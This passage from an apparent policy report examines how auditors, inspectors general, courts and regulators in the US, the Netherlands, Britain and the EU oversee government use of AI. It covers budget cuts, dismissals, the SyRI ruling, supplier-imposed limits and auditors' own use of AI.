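Congress largely decides what the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines. According to Brown, congressional requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources. A tool that has caused no complaints or headlines will rarely be a committee's priority, so the lack of complaints can also keep auditors from examining it.

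### Overseers have sponsors too

Auditors and watchdogs are also agencies, with budgets and careers to protect. In Niskanen's model, a sponsor pays for output it values. An auditor's findings often embarrass the people who set its budget or choose its head, so the sponsor has a reason to fund less auditing and the auditor has a reason to soften its criticism.

The auditor also has a reason to choose subjects that please the sponsor. GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, about $68 for every dollar of its budget, and cites the figure when it asks for money. An audit that led an agency to stop a model from wrongly refusing benefits would increase public spending. GAO also counted 1,295 improvements that year that saved nothing, so money isn't its only measure. But the first of its five priorities for 2027 is fraud, waste and abuse. Given these incentives,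 GAO is more likely to audit a fraud model that misses fraudsters than one that wrongly flags honest people.

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate from inside each large American agency, have less protection than GAO. The president can remove them, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen (17 by CBS News's count) with a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). Eight of those dismissed sued, including the inspectors general of Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services and the Small Business Administration.

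In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss another protected official. The law on inspectors general, like OMB's rules on high-impact AI, carried little practical penalty for violations.

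Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 per cent fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, the offices issued on average 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024.

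A government shutdown took up 43 of those 182 days, which could account for much of the fall. But it does not explain why output fell most in the offices that lost the most staff. The inspectors general for Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development lost 25 to 31 per cent of their staff, and their investigative reports fell by 54 to 59 per cent. (The IRS, although part of the Treasury, has a separate inspector general.) The Partnership for Public Service points out that investigations are mostly optional, so a shrinking office cuts them first. AI audits that no law requires could be cut in the same way.

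Staff who remain may also find it harder to do their jobs. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that 11 current and former employees accused some inspectors general of boosting the president in ways that breach their offices' independence. The Homeland Security inspector general complained to Congress in March 2026 that the department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026).

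GAO has fared better, but mainly because the two chambers of Congress disagree. Its direct funding has stayed at $811.9 million in 2025 and 2026, while pay and prices have risen. In 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut it by 48 per cent, but the proposal did not become law. MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul* reports that Democrats linked the proposal to White House anger over GAO's inquiries into spending that the administration had withheld.

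The House committee tried again on 20 May 2026, voting 34–28 to give GAO $611.9 million for 2027 and bar it from suing the executive branch over withheld funds, according to Legis1. Committee Democrats estimated that this budget would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. In November, Senate Republican appropriators proposed the full $860 million GAO had requested, without the ban. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025, and that Republicans were trying to confirm one before Democrats took control. Temporary funding at the 2026 level runs out on 11 December.

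GAO would shrink even with the Senate's figure of $860 million. It had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 and has 3,353 in 2026, and it expects that amount to pay for 3,210.

Overseers also need cooperation from the people they examine. When GAO reviewed the government's AI requirements in 2025, OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its auditors, though the science office sent written comments.

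### Homeland Security's civil rights offices

The deepest cuts were to three offices that Congress had required Homeland Security to have. The largest, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, investigated complaints against the department. The other two were ombudsman offices, one for people in immigration detention and one for people applying for visas or citizenship.

On 21 March 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, shut down the department's civil rights office and fired most of its 150 staff, which froze about 600 investigations, according to ProPublica. The department wanted to save money and called this office and two other oversight offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations" (Michigan Public, 2025). After advocacy groups sued, the department told the court it would keep all three open with far fewer people. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's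 *Reported* lists the planned staffing and the approximate staffing before the cuts.

| Office | Staff before | Planned staff, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | 140 | 22 |
| Immigration Detention Ombudsman | 100 | 5 to 7 |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman | 40 | 8 to 10 |

Judge Reyes, who also heard the inspectors general's case, refused on 23 May to halt the cuts while the lawsuit continued. According to *Denouncing into the Void*, a report by the human rights group WOLA, the civil rights office was 80 per cent smaller a year after the closure and the detention ombudsman's office was 96 per cent smaller, counting contractors.

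The Department of Homeland Security listed 183 uses of AI in 2024, when its civil rights office had about 140 people, or 1.3 uses per person. The department's 2025 inventory lists 238 uses, and the office's planned staff of 22 would have nearly 11 each. This is a crude version of the examiner ratio, since probably few of the staff could test software and many of the uses have nothing to do with civil rights.

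The office had nevertheless changed how the department used AI at least once. After reports that ICE had run facial recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, the office investigated and ICE agreed to new oversight, according to ProPublica's *They Don't Care About Civil Rights*. Migrant Insider's *Not Our Job Anymore* describes a report by the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, that found the office's oversight of facial recognition had stopped. Officers began using the face-matching app Mobile Fortify in May 2025, two months after the office closed. By April 2026 the department was also using AI to sort tips and review data from phones, FedScoop reported.

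WOLA considered the offices far too small for a department of about 240,000 employees even before the cuts, and thought they lacked the power to start investigations or enforce their recommendations. They mostly answered complaints, including more than 3,000 at the civil rights office in fiscal year 2023. People can still complain about a face match, but far fewer staff remain to read the complaints.

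### Dutch, British and European overseers

Courts have sometimes stopped a system that auditors never examined. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined tax, benefit, housing, debt and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods and did not tell people when it flagged them. Rights groups, two well-known writers and the country's largest trade union federation sued.

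On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the government had refused to disclose the risk model, so nobody could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI.

The case got around the main weakness of fire alarms because Dutch law let organisations sue on behalf of people who did not know they were affected. But the ruling came more than five years after the SyRI rules were introduced in 2014, and it ended only that system. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that lets public bodies and some private ones pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics compared the law to SyRI.

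The Netherlands Court of Audit, which chooses its own subjects, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed its basic requirements. It later counted 433 AI systems. Examining them all at nine a year would take 48 years, though many are experiments, and the court chose the original nine partly for their effect on citizens.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of childcare claimants' nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. Such fines move money within the state, so they probably hurt officials more through bad publicity than through their budgets. The data protection authority has also coordinated Dutch oversight of algorithms since 2023, but it did not catch every system early. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a risk profile to decide which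 students to check for grant fraud. Journalists found that almost all the accused students they could trace had a migration background. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million for repayments.

Britain's auditors reached the advances model sooner because they examine DWP's accounts every year. In July 2023, 14 months after the National Audit Office says the model came into use, its report on the accounts noted that the department had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects on different groups. The auditors' main concern was fraud and error, but the annual audit gave them a regular reason to ask about the model. The government must also reply in writing to each recommendation in a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which makes it harder to let one drop. Britain's data protection regulator has been gentler than its Dutch counterpart, and since 2022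 it has generally preferred public reprimands to large fines for public bodies.

The European Union planned oversight on a much larger scale. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats most AI used to decide on public benefits, or to assess people in policing and migration, as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

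The delay gives those governments time to hire specialists, but it also gives agencies more time to deploy tools under the old rules. The original Act gave public bodies until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. It also let each country decide whether regulators could fine public bodies. A regulator that can fine companies but not public bodies must rely on orders and publicity when a ministry breaks the rules.

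### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the government can restrict what officials do with it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to build profiles of people from data the government can legally buy.

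Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to break the law, and that elected leaders and military commanders, not a contractor, should decide how to carry out lawful missions. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. By late November the government's purchasing agency was offering Claude to agencies at a discount.

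A supplier may know a model's weaknesses better than its customer does, and a contract can bind an agency faster than a new law. But voters cannot remove a company's managers, and a company that depends on government revenue has reason to give in to the government. The government could also switch suppliers, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the break.

A supplier's limits also cover only the uses it has thought to prohibit. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have prevented a benefits office from using a biased fraud model, and a supplier may not see enough of an agency's work to know that the agency is using one.

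### Auditors who use AI

Overseers who cannot hire more people may turn to software. Brown told senators that GAO plans to use more AI in its audits to make up for a smaller workforce, and that this will require spending on technology and training. AI could search contracts for tools that an agency forgot to list, or sort thousands of complaints by the system that caused them.

AI could help auditors even more with testing. Suppose a model flags 12 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another. To be reasonably sure of detecting that gap, auditors need about 3,800 cases from each group. Reading 7,600 files at 20 minutes each would take more than 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. If the agency hands over the model and the data, a computer can score every case again in minutes. Human investigators would still have to check whether the flagged people had done anything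 wrong.

The main obstacle for outside overseers is access to agencies' AI systems, and better software does not give them that access. In March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). OMB has also cautioned agencies against requiring suppliers of language models to disclose the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Auditors can test a model's answers without the weights, but only if the contract lets them run it.

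Auditors who use AI also take on some of the problems they are looking for. They have to check the tool for mistakes, and they may buy it from the same companies that supply the agency. An auditor whose software summarises an agency's files could miss an important email, much as a caseworker could.

### What has made agencies accept scrutiny

Independent funding helps when the overseer also controls its own staff and leadership. In Britain a parliamentary commission, not the Treasury, examines the National Audit Office's budget, and only a vote of both Houses can remove the office's head, who serves a single ten-year term. The president cannot dismiss the American comptroller general, who runs GAO for a 15-year term, so opponents have attacked the agency's budget instead. Congress had not reduced funding for inspectors general's offices on average since 2024, the Partnership for Public Service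 found, but the president still removed their leaders and the offices lost nearly a fifth of their staff.

Agencies answer questions more readily before they get a tool than afterwards, because they still need approval. British departments cooperated with the Cabinet Office's checks on technology partly because they could not otherwise spend the money. A 2019 San Francisco ordinance requires city departments to get the elected supervisors' approval for surveillance technology and to publish a policy on its use. Such rules also delay useful tools. The San Francisco police found the process slow, and in March 2024 voters allowed them to use new technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

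Requiring approval for contracts protects the public only if the approver asks about harm. In 2025 the US Treasury began requiring secretary-level approval for every new contract, to control costs. GAO found that the IRS could then renew a contract for a data platform that supports several AI tools for only six months at a time, and that it cancelled a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. The rule gave the department tight control over IRS purchases but did not require anyone to test a model. It would be more useful to require that contracts give outside auditors the right to test the system before the agency signs them. Without such a right, FEMA could not make a supplier test its planning tool after the award.

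Appeal rights work best when people know what they are appealing against. Since 2017, French law has required public bodies that use an algorithm to reach an individual decision to say so in that decision. In Houston, the school district used a private company's formula to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers knew about the scores but could not check them, because the company kept the formula secret. Their union sued, claiming that this denied them a fair process, and in 2017 a federal judge let the claim go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.
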